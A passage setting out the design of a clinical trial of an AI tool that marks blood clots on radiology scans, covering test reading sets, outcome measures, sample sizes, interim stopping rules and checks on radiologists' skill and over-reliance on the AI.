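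Everyone reads the first set without AI to measure baseline skill. After that, each group reads the test scans the same way it reads live ones that month. Each test uses new scans from a large collection. Comparing B with A on the ten scans where the AI erred shows how much harm its wrong advice does. If individual scores on those scans have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the margin of error for the difference is about five points. The harm in daily work may be greater, because radiologists will probably be more alert in a test.

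The month 6 test can also compare ways of showing the advice. Radiologists in groups B and D see the AI's marks immediately on half of the scans, and only after recording a first answer on the other half. The researchers count errors separately for scans where the AI's advice was right and where it was wrong, and record the time per scan. At three minutes a scan, the three tests take six hours per radiologist, or 1,440 hours in total.

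The main outcome is the share of clots that the original reports miss. The trial also records reading time, deaths and readmissions within 90 days, and false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary blood-thinning drugs. Groups A and C work under the same conditions for the first 11 months, as do B and D, so the researchers can combine each pair. If each radiologist reads 200 such scans a year and 15% show a clot, each combined group will see about 3,300 clots in that time. Chance alone would be unlikely to reduce the share missed from 6% to 4%, or from 198 clots to 132.

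An independent committee examines the results after three, six and nine months. It stops the trial if the AI groups miss more clots than the other groups by over two standard errors. At three months, for example, 78 missed clots in the AI groups against 54 in the others would be enough. With three checks, the committee has roughly a 5% chance of stopping the trial of a harmless tool by bad luck, which is a reasonable risk to take in order to catch a dangerous one early.

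The committee does not stop the trial early for success. Stopping early would prevent the hospitals from learning about habituation and skill, and the specialist's review already protects patients whose radiologists have no AI. The manufacturer must agree not to update the software during the trial. If an update couldn't wait, the trial would have to start again, because the earlier data would come from a different tool.

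The hospitals should decide before the trial how they will respond to the results. For instance, if group D misses noticeably more clots than group A in month 12, radiologists who use the AI could spend one day a week reading without it, and the hospitals could test them again after three months. If group B does worse than group C, the month 12 test will show whether radiologists have started following the AI's errors or ignoring its correct marks. Because the researchers have the AI's output for every scan, they can work out which scans the AI handled better alone than with a radiologist. The hospitals would need a second trial before letting the AI handle those scans by itself.
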